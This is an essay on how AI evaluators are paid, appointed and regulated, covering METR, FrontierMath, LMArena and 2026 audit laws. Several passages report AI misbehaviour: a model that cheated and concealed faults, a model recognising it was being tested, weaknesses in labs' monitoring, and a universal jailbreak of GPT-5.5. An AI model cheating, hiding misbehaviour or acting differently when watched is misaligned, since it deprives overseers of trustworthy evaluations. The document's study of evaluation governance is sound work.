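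Anthropic warned in a stock market filing on 2 November that it might be nearing the threshold, and in an updated filing on 10 November it treated the threshold as reached, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*. METR published its work between the two filings, on 5 November. The timing suggests that this work influenced the change, although Anthropic also cited what it expected from its next models.

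Anthropic's later delay is weaker evidence of METR's influence. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company would start training its next model at least six weeks late. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that a filing of 26 October, ten days before METR's report, had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. It adds that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original schedule, so outsiders can't confirm how long the delay was.

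### OpenAI's hidden funding of FrontierMath

Readers could see that Anthropic had redacted METR's report, but Epoch AI introduced its FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI had paid for it. On 20 December OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 25%, far above any earlier model. At about the same time, Epoch AI acknowledged the funding in a revised version of its paper.

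Some mathematicians who had written problems learned only then that OpenAI was the funder and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch AI's leaders, said the contract had barred Epoch AI from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch. He said it had been a mistake not to insist on being open with contributors. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and Epoch AI was preparing a separate set that OpenAI couldn't see.

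There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. The damage came from the secrecy, which deprived contributors of a choice and made a legitimate score look suspicious. Disclosure has to come before the work starts, because a mathematician who objected to helping OpenAI couldn't take back a problem that OpenAI had already read.

Epoch AI later published its much lower score for the public version of o3, so OpenAI's funding didn't stop it from publishing an unfavourable result. It now lists its funders and explains which FrontierMath problems OpenAI owns and which ones Epoch withholds from the company. This lets outsiders ask whether a model does better on the problems its developer has seen. If the two sets are equally hard, a large gap would suggest contamination and a small one would be reassuring.

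### The LMArena dispute

LMArena rates models by having visitors vote between the answers of two unnamed models. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues argued that it treated the companies it ranked unequally, giving a few large developers an advantage. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4, and that developers could choose which results to make public. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models had together received about 30%.

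LMArena replied that any developer could submit models for private testing, that it had published this policy, and that it listed only models available to the public. It also argued that new votes after release would remove any advantage a developer had gained by luck in private testing, and it disputed some of the study's figures and simulations. Several of the study's authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard, which is also a conflict of interest, though the study listed their affiliations on its first page.

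Part of the dispute is statistical. If a developer submits 27 identical copies of a model, and chance typically moves each score by about 10 points in either direction, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. LMArena is right that fresh votes would gradually remove that error. But if the 27 variants differ, the developer can pick the one voters like best, and fresh votes will confirm its popularity. Its rating would then accurately measure how much voters like it, but could exaggerate how good it is at anything else.

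A few weeks earlier, a version of Meta's Llama 4 tuned for conversation had reached second place on LMArena's leaderboard, while the version Meta released to the public later ranked far lower. LMArena publicly criticised Meta's conduct and changed its own policies, which is evidence that it could confront a large developer.

That was before LMArena had much revenue to lose. It now sells evaluations to some of the developers it ranks, and the service includes samples of user feedback. Singh and colleagues had complained about two advantages, private testing and access to data, and LMArena now has a financial reason to offer more of both. Charging openly could also make access fairer if every developer can buy the same service at the same price. Nobody has shown that paying customers get better ratings. LMArena could make this much easier to check by listing them on the leaderboard, with the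 number of variants each has tested privately.

### What published reports leave out

Outsiders seldom see the decisions that determine which reports are published and what they say. A company may never invite a strict evaluator. The evaluator may refuse terms it considers too restrictive, or the company may end the project early. A finished report may stay private or be published in a milder form than its first draft.

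These decisions occasionally become public. Anthropic explained in the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that Apollo had begun testing but declined to give a formal assessment, because the model so often recognised that it was being tested. Apollo thought it would need many more experiments to learn much. Without that note, readers would have seen no Apollo result and couldn't have told whether the evaluator was being scientifically cautious or the company had refused to publish. METR's disclosure of the dropped computing check is useful for the same reason.

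Missing reports can make evaluators look biased even if they are all honest. Suppose 40 paid evaluators each write a report, and 20 of the reports are unfavourable. If clients block 11 of those, the public will see 29 reports, of which 9 (31%) are unfavourable. If half of unpaid evaluators' reports are unfavourable, someone comparing the two groups might wrongly accuse the paid evaluators of softening their findings. Unpublished drug trials had a similar effect.

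Softened reports are even harder to find, because they still get published. Comparing METR's private text on Anthropic with the public version could show whether Anthropic removed only technical evidence, as METR's description implies, or also made the risk look smaller. It wouldn't reveal anything METR's staff had decided not to write. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the private text.

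### A test for drift

Researchers could still learn a lot from published reports if they coded many of them in the same way. Two people should code each report separately, without seeing the names of the evaluator and the payer. A third person could record the payment and approval terms.

| Feature to code | Possible categories | A difficult case |
|---|---|---|
| Payer | The assessed company, another company, a government, donors | METR takes free tokens but no fees |
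| Approval rights | None, limited redaction, redaction of anything non-public, approval of the whole text | OpenAI had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, but METR could freely publish parts based on public information |
| Topic | Misuse, loss of control, incidents, social effects, company conduct | Faster AI research raises risks but may attract investors |
| Main finding | Favourable, mixed, unfavourable | METR judged Anthropic's risk low but its threshold plausibly crossed |
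| Recommendation | None, more testing, a repair, no release, a decision by lawmakers | Apollo advised against a version that Anthropic didn't plan to sell |

The researchers would then compare paid and unpaid reports on the same model, or on models with similar abilities released within a few months of each other. Without this matching, they could mistake differences between models for differences between evaluators. METR's list of model evaluations illustrates the problem, because its partnership reports all cover American models and its three other reports cover Chinese ones. All the reports are also unpaid, so researchers can't use the list to study fees.

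METR's three-week tests of the monitoring systems at Anthropic and OpenAI are the one fairly close comparison between the two companies in its work. METR found weaknesses at both. Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI said it had patched the faults affecting its live systems, but that METR hadn't verified this. A single comparison can't rule out a subtle bias, but it counts against the claim that METR goes easy on Anthropic because some of METR's donors may own Anthropic shares.

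A convincing test would need many more reports. Suppose researchers collect 40 paid and 40 unpaid reports, and find that 30% of the paid ones and 50% of the unpaid ones are unfavourable. The difference is 20 percentage points. Its standard error is

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 40 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 40) ≈ 0.107

Multiplying this by 1.96 gives a margin of about 21 points, so the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 41. The results are therefore consistent with anything from no effect to a very large one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 20 points, the size observed here, the researchers would need about 90 reports in each group. To detect a difference of 10 points, between 40% and 50%, they would need about 385 in each group.

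This calculation overstates the precision because it treats every report as independent, when one evaluator tends to use the same methods and standards each time. If each evaluator wrote five reports, and the correlation between reports by the same evaluator were 0.2, the interval would widen to about −8 to 48. The study of 75 system cards found only about 166 outside evaluations, many of them probably too brief to code. There may therefore be too few evaluations to detect an effect as small as the one researchers found in bond ratings.

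A better design would follow the same evaluators over time. LMArena, for example, ranked models before and after it began selling to their developers, and other organisations tested many of the same models throughout. If the ratings of its customers' models rose relative to their scores elsewhere after the customers started paying, that would be evidence of client influence. The researchers would have to choose the comparison tests in advance; otherwise they could search until they found a set that gave the answer they expected.

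### Client influence in the published record

There is good evidence that companies influence what the public learns. Documented examples include Anthropic's redactions, its cancelled check, and the contract that hid OpenAI's role in FrontierMath. According to Bot Mutiny, METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. This first-hand statement of the motive is stronger evidence than an anonymous complaint relayed by a politician.

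Evidence that companies changed evaluators' conclusions is much weaker. METR contradicted Anthropic on a question that mattered to the company just before its share sale. The result also surprised METR's own team, who hadn't predicted much acceleration, according to thezvi. One team member had been in job talks with Anthropic but turned down its offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Anthropic's influence could still have softened the tone, but it is unlikely to have had a large effect on the main finding.

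Tone is harder to judge. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated often and concealed some of its misbehaviour, yet METR called this "a reassuring sign" about OpenAI's ability to catch something worse, because OpenAI had detected and reported the faults. METR also warned that fewer visible faults in a later model could mean better concealment. The argument is sensible, but a company would also be pleased to read it. Readers can't tell from the text alone whether such a passage reflects drift or careful thinking.

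Few published reports come from evaluators known to have been paid by the company they assessed, so the record shows little about how payment affects evaluations. METR's willingness to criticise Anthropic doesn't establish that Faculty would do the same, because Faculty's owner has a contract and a large business to protect. Faculty's first full report on Anthropic will be more informative about the effect of fees than another METR report.

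### Depoliticisation in the published record

These reports provide little support for the charge that evaluators keep political questions out of debate. METR's technical assessment gave people something specific to argue about, and they argued more about who should control the pace of AI research. thezvi wanted Congress to investigate, and Lorica linked the finding to the problem of defining AI-driven self-improvement in regulation. Other commentators called it contradictory for Anthropic to warn about AI while speeding up its development.

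Evaluators often use the companies' own standards. METR judged GPT-5.6 Sol against a threshold in OpenAI's framework and Anthropic's models against a threshold in Anthropic's policy. It didn't declare either company's releases acceptable, which would have been the clearest way to turn a public choice into a technical one. But the choice still stayed with the companies, because they had written the rules. According to Rodriguez, when Anthropic announced that it had crossed its threshold, it said only that it was evaluating the implications.

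## Legal duties and other ways to pay and appoint evaluators

Most arrangements between developers and evaluators are voluntary, so a developer that dislikes its evaluator can let the arrangement lapse. Three state laws passed in 2026 go further. Illinois will require the largest developers to have a yearly outside audit, and California has written rules for auditors. But all three laws still let developers choose and pay their assessors.

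### The Illinois audit

According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, Illinois is the first state to mandate independent audits of leading AI developers. The law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), applies the audit to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the previous year. From 2028 each must hire a third party every year to check whether it has followed the Act's rules on safety frameworks and disclosure. The main terms are these:

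- Independence: neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other.
- Payment: the developer may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the results.
- Access: the auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can make the auditor read them on its premises and can restrict note taking.
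- Content: the report must cover the developer's compliance and internal controls, the methods, the names of the audit staff and any conflicts of interest they have.
- Publication: within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

The duty to publish may be the most valuable of these, because it prevents a developer from withholding an unfavourable audit. The right to evidence is also stronger than anything METR has had in its pre-release tests, where OpenAI could decline to answer a question.

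However, the developer makes the redactions. It has to describe and justify them, but the Act does not give the auditor a right to dispute them in public, although METR can do this at Anthropic. State officials also receive the redacted copy, and if they ask for access to the report, the developer can still apply the redactions the Act permits. The officials may therefore have trouble judging whether the developer removed a trade secret or something embarrassing.

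The Act doesn't define "financial interest". Owning shares clearly counts, but it is much less clear whether Accenture's sales of services based on Claude would, and a court might have to decide. The hope of being hired again can't count, since the Act expressly allows payment, and an annual audit gives the developer a chance to change auditors every year.

The auditor also mostly checks the developer against a framework the developer wrote, including its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so a company with a weak framework could pass by following it. The Act protects safety staff who report dangers to state or federal officials or to certain colleagues, but it doesn't cover reports to the auditor. An engineer who told the auditor about a monitoring failure would be protected only if some other law applied.

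The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company with annual revenue of $65 billion, roughly the rate Reuters reported for Anthropic in the summer of 2026, takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. Bad publicity or a lawsuit over an accident would probably worry such a company more than the penalty.

Illinois requires considerably more than other states do. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the existing California and New York laws only require leading developers to describe how they use third parties.

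### California's two laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. SB 813 gives California's Government Operations Agency until 2028 to write criteria for "independent verification organizations", AI auditors that the state recognises as expert (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). No developer has to hire one. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office had earlier proposed a state commission of industry experts, academics and officials to write voluntary safety standards, but the final law does not include one.

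Under SB 813, a verifier may charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates", provided the fee doesn't depend on the outcome. The criteria say the verifier should have no "operational or management dependence" on that company. They don't mention financial dependence in the same sentence, so a verifier that earned all its income from one developer might still qualify. The agency must also consider how applicants manage conflicts of interest, and could use that duty to write a stricter rule.

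SB 813 gives verifiers no right to access a developer's models or records. They must report yearly to the agency and the legislature on their methods and on relevant changes in their funding, but not on what they found at each client. They can lose their designation over conflicts that impair their independence.

If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit under a recognised standard is relevant evidence, though not conclusive. This could encourage developers to volunteer for audits, but it also gives them a reason to shop for a favourable one.

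AB 1405 more closely regulates the people who conduct audits. From 2029, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must register before selling or conducting an audit of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. A registered auditor can't review a system it helped to design or run, or assign to an audit anyone who worked on the same subject for the client in the previous 12 months. Staff can't seek or negotiate a job with the client during the audit.

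The rule on job talks would have applied to the METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic if METR's assessment had been an audit of this kind. It probably wasn't, because METR was measuring the pace of research, not checking compliance with a state law. Much of the work that matters most for AI risk could fall outside the registry for the same reason.

Earlier versions of AB 1405 would also have barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law doesn't, so an evaluator could begin job talks with a client within days of finishing its audit. Accountants can follow their own profession's independence rules instead of the bill's.

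An auditor's report under AB 1405 goes to the client, with no duty to publish it. The report must list any material gaps in the evidence or access the auditor received, which would help an official or judge who later obtained a copy.

The registry may be expensive for small evaluators. The agency estimated that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). If 40 auditors registered and their fees had to cover the lower figure, each would pay $125,000 a year. The fee would be much lower if hundreds of firms that audit hiring software and similar products also registered.

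Jefferson Public Radio reported that Newsom also asked a group of experts to advise by November 2026 on whether developers of the most powerful systems should have to accept embedded evaluators, and whether the state should define what counts as an adequate audit. The group doesn't appear to have published its recommendations yet. They could matter a great deal, because SB 813 and AB 1405 regulate auditors but don't require any leading developer to give one access.

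People who favour outside assessment disagree about how much a mandate would help. Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that strong legal requirements can prevent testing that companies do only for show. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology replied that organisations tend to do the minimum when they assess something only because the law requires it, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. New York City's hiring law supports his worry. But the problem is worse in a voluntary system, because companies can choose to do no assessment at all.

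### The European code and the White House accord

The European Union published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which carries fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

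Signatories agree to have qualified independent outsiders test models that pose systemic risks, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a suitable evaluator after searching early. If they can't find one, they must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is reasonable in a field this small, but a company that offers unattractive terms might find that nobody suitable applies.

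Under the code, developers should also give some outside evaluators free access for monitoring after release, and should not retaliate against them for publishing their findings responsibly. These terms deal more directly than the American laws do with evaluators' wish to be invited back. Like those laws, the code lets the developer choose the evaluator and does not create a separate payer.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September 2026, is much looser. President Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

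Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight: technical controls inside the company, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The accord names no common auditor or testing method, and the companies will meet regularly to develop standards themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves".

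The board committee could be useful, because findings that go only to the safety team may never reach anyone who can stop a release. But the directors owe their duties to the company, and the four layers don't include publication.

| Text | Must the developer use an outsider? | Who chooses and normally pays | Evaluator's access | Who gets the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, yearly from 2028 | Developer | All materials reasonably necessary | The public, with redactions |
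| California SB 813 | No | Developer | No right | No rule on individual reports |
| California AB 1405 | No, but auditors must register | Developer | No right, but the report must list gaps | The client |
| EU code | Signatories, with exceptions | Developer | Adequate for the tests | The European AI Office |
| White House accord | Yes, but unenforceable | Developer | Unspecified | A committee of the company's board |

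### Accreditation and oversight of auditors

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord has a large gap because it doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts. Two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai gives the example of an evaluator that helped design the controls it is reviewing and agrees to a narrow scope. Customers could easily mistake its favourable report for approval of the whole system.

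Desai's remedy includes minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties before the work starts, independent review of the work's quality and, where appropriate, accreditation. An accredited assessor has shown an outside body that it is competent and impartial, and can lose its accreditation if it isn't. Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and would gain customers if companies took her advice, but her description of the gap is still correct.

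Accreditation would help most with incompetence and undisclosed ties. It would do much less to reduce the incentive to please clients, since accredited firms can still want to be rehired. Accreditors also usually charge the firms they accredit, so they have a similar incentive to please those firms. Because there is still no agreed way to test for some of the most serious risks, a demanding scheme could reward firms with good paperwork and exclude small research groups with better ideas.

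Brundage and colleagues also want accreditation, with different certificates for different specialities. They call for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and for cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors, in either direction. They also want standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor. Standard terms would stop a company from choosing the evaluator that accepts the weakest contract, but it could still choose the one with the most lenient methods.

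Accounting rules add two limits that could be applied to AI evaluation. American law bars an auditor from selling an audit client certain other services, such as designing its financial systems. A broad version of this rule would keep a consulting firm from evaluating a model while building a business on it. The international ethics code for accountants treats an audit firm's independence as threatened when a public company provides more than 15% of its fees, and normally requires the firm to step down after five such years in a row.

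The second limit would be hard to apply to specialist AI evaluators. A firm with clients of equal size needs at least seven to keep each below 15% of its income. Irregular's four known clients would each provide 25% if they paid equally and were its only clients. Because there are so few leading developers, an evaluator would have to find other kinds of work, some of which could create new conflicts. A cap of about 30% might be more realistic at first.

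Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation and would use standards approved by the government. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal. The PCAOB inspects the firms that audit American public companies and raises most of its money through a compulsory fee on those companies.

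The PCAOB's record shows why such a body is useful and why it needs watching. In its 2023 inspections, it found that auditors had failed to gather enough evidence for their opinion in about 46% of the audits it reviewed. It picks many risky audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. Still, readers of the original reports could hardly have spotted these failures. In 2017 the accounting firm KPMG dismissed several partners after learning that the firm had obtained secret lists of upcoming inspections, with help from people it had hired from the PCAOB. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board, though the provision didn't survive in the Senate.

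### Six ways to pay and appoint

Brundage and colleagues think researchers should urgently explore ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Each of the main options would make auditors dependent on something else instead.

| Design | Dependence it removes | Dependence it creates or leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Company pays and chooses | On donors and public budgets | On the company's wish to hire the evaluator again |
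| Company pays, public body assigns | On the company's choice of evaluator | On the assigning body |
| Pooled levy | On any single company's fee | On the fund's managers and the industry's total income |
| Government funding | On company fees | On budgets, ministers and their priorities |
| Philanthropy | On fees and ministers | On a few donors, their interests and their investments |
| Insurers or customers pay | On the developer's fee | On what the payer wants to know, and on whether it wants AI to spread |

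None of these designs gives an evaluator access to an unreleased model, so even a team paid by a neutral fund may be unable to test one. Access needs a separate rule, such as the Illinois auditor's right to necessary materials.

### Assigned evaluators

Having a public body assign the evaluator is probably the cheapest large improvement. The company still pays, so it costs the government little, but the company can't reward a lenient evaluator with another contract. Assignment was part of the Gujarat reform, though the experiment didn't test it separately from the other changes.

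In 2010, after inflated credit ratings had contributed to the financial crisis, the US Senate voted to have a board assign rating agencies to complex new securities. The final law replaced this with a study, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never adopted the system. Critics objected that a guaranteed share of the work would weaken an agency's reason to do it well. This is a serious objection to purely random assignment, but a board assigning AI evaluators could address it by giving more work to those whose findings are confirmed when someone else repeats the test.

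For AI, the board would need a list of evaluators qualified for each subject. If only two organisations can test a model's ability to help make a pathogen, random assignment between them achieves little, and a developer could probably learn to please both. Developers will also object to handing secrets to a firm they didn't choose. The board could let them reject an evaluator for a stated reason, such as a security failure or work for a rival, and publish the number of rejections.

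### A pooled levy

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told Jefferson Public Radio that AI audits could repeat the mistakes of bond rating. She wants companies and governments to pool money for evaluators instead.

A small levy could raise a lot by the standards of the field. In 2026 Axios put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion, and Reuters put Anthropic's annual rate at more than $65 billion. Together they come to about $135 billion. A levy of 0.05% would therefore raise

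0.0005 × $135 billion = $67.5 million a year,

or about $68 million. That is roughly eight times what METR spent in 2024.

The $135 billion is a reported run rate, not audited income. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and the two figures date from different months. If the companies' audited income were $90 billion, the levy would raise $45 million. A real levy would use audited accounts and cover more companies. It would also need a rule for a company like Google, which earns most of its revenue from advertising. A charge based on the computing power used for training might be fairer, though it would be harder to verify.

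If each evaluator costs $500,000 a year, including pay, computing and overheads, $67.5 million would support 135 people, more than four times METR's technical staff. Finding 135 qualified people without ties to the companies would be harder than raising the money, and a sudden levy might mostly push up salaries. The fund could spend part of its first years' income on training evaluators.

The Illinois Act makes every large developer pay a share of the state's costs for administering the law. Legislators could extend that charge to cover auditors' fees but have not, so each developer will pay its own auditor separately.

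A levy can still give the industry influence. American drug companies have paid fees toward the Food and Drug Administration's reviews since 1992. In return, the agency accepted deadlines for its decisions, and it renegotiates the programme with the companies every five years. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs, although the agency disputed some of their data. An AI evaluation fund that needed companies' consent every few years could face similar pressure to test quickly. Congress or a state could reduce this pressure by fixing the rate in law for a long period and keeping companies off the committee that distributes the money.

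### Insurers, customers and donors

Insurers have paid for honest product tests before. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, buys cars from dealers, crashes them and publishes the results. Car makers can't stop it from doing so. The insurers want accurate results because they pay for the accidents.

An AI insurer would have a similar interest in accurate tests, but only for losses it covers. If its policy pays at most $500 million, it loses the same amount whether a model causes $500 million or $20 billion of damage, so it has little reason to pay for research on the worst outcomes. It would also ignore harms that the policy excludes. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle quickly which AI risks insurers may exclude, which would at least make these gaps visible. Insurers can't buy an unreleased model as they can a car, so the developer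 would have to give their testers access.

Insurers may also go from paying for evaluations to selling them. Desai praises a joint service from the American accountants' institute and AIUC, an AI underwriting company. It combines an ordinary audit of controls with technical tests of AI agents, and repeats the tests every quarter. Frequent retesting suits AI agents because they change so often. But a company that profits from certificates has a reason to issue them, and only its insurance losses would give it a reason to withhold them.

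Large customers can demand tests as a condition of buying. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments do this, especially for defence and health. A hospital system wants to know whether a model gives safe advice, but may not care what the developer's unreleased models do inside the company. Donors are better placed to pay for research no customer wants to buy, including work on loss of control.

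### Federally funded research centres

The United States already has about forty federally funded research and development centres, which depend on government contracts, have access to companies' confidential information and face strict limits on other business. Nonprofits, universities and companies run them under long-term agreements with a sponsoring agency. RAND runs several, and the Aerospace Corporation runs one that advises the government on rockets and satellites.

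Federal rules let these centres see government and supplier data, including trade secrets, that ordinary contractors can't see. In exchange, they have to operate in the public interest, avoid organisational conflicts of interest and disclose their affairs fully to the sponsor. They can't use their privileged position to compete with private firms, and their agreements bar them from bidding against those firms for other federal contracts. Each agreement lasts up to five years, and the sponsor has to review the centre before renewing the agreement.

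The Aerospace Corporation exists because of a conflict much like Accenture's. In the 1950s the US Air Force hired a private company, Ramo-Wooldridge, to oversee the technical side of its ballistic missile programme, so the company saw the secrets of many missile manufacturers. The Air Force barred it from making hardware for the programme, but rivals that had to share their secrets still complained, especially after it merged in 1958 with a manufacturer, Thompson Products. A congressional committee recommended moving the work to a nonprofit, and the Air Force set up the Aerospace Corporation in 1960.

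An AI version could employ several hundred evaluators on five-year agreements and forbid them from selling anything to developers. This would remove the second line of business and most of the fear of losing a single contract. Developers might also be more willing to share secrets with an organisation that could never become a competitor or work for one.

The sponsor's influence would remain, because an adviser without commercial clients can still drift toward the conclusions its one client hopes for. Mai Elliott's history *RAND in Southeast Asia* (2010) describes how RAND's first interviews with Viet Cong prisoners, in 1964, found them disciplined and committed. A new project leader, Leon Gouré, then reported that American air power was wearing down their morale. The Air Force, RAND's main sponsor, liked this conclusion, but some of Gouré's colleagues thought the evidence didn't support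 it. RAND eventually replaced him.

A research centre would also need more than a government contract to get access to an AI company. Existing centres often see suppliers' data because those suppliers sell to the same agency. The government could copy this by making access a condition of its AI purchases, but a company willing to give up federal business could still refuse.

### Government evaluators without guaranteed access

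Government institutes have good technical staff and don't need company fees, but voluntary access can still leave them unable to check whether a model's final safeguards work. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release in 2026. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute found a universal jailbreak, a way to bypass the safeguards for many kinds of request, after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its other outside testers had confirmed this. The institute could not verify the final version, and OpenAI released the model.

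The institute could find a fault but had no power to delay the release until it had checked the fix, though the fix may well have worked. Transformer argues that no developer, including OpenAI, should make the release decision alone. A more modest rule would require a retest whenever a government evaluator finds a serious fault, with a deadline so that retesting can't delay a release indefinitely.

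Political direction is a separate weakness, as the institutes' changes of remit in 2025 showed. Governments can also easily replace the person in charge at short notice. Transformer, citing another outlet, reports that the American institute, CAISI, had chosen Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, as its director, but that the Commerce Department changed its mind during his onboarding. The reported replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. He may be perfectly qualified, and some people would have objected to a director from the companies CAISI tests.

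Outsiders also can't judge a government's tests if they don't know the rules. Trump ordered officials to complete a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models by August 2026. They finished on time, but the White House wouldn't comment on whether it planned to publish the framework, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Some secrecy makes sense for questions about weapons, but much less for the rules on who chooses the models, who sees the results and what happens after a failure.

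The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, has stronger protections. It can demand evidence by law, it publishes its findings, and it doesn't write the regulations or promote the industry. Its members serve fixed five-year terms, though Trump removed one early in 2025. An AI evaluator with similar powers wouldn't need a developer's invitation, and its duty to publish would make political pressure easier to see. Congress would have to create such an evaluator. The Frontier Act, a bill that would write testing requirements into federal law, had supporters from both parties in the autumn of 2026, but one supporter was still calling for a committee vote, according to Jefferson Public Radio.
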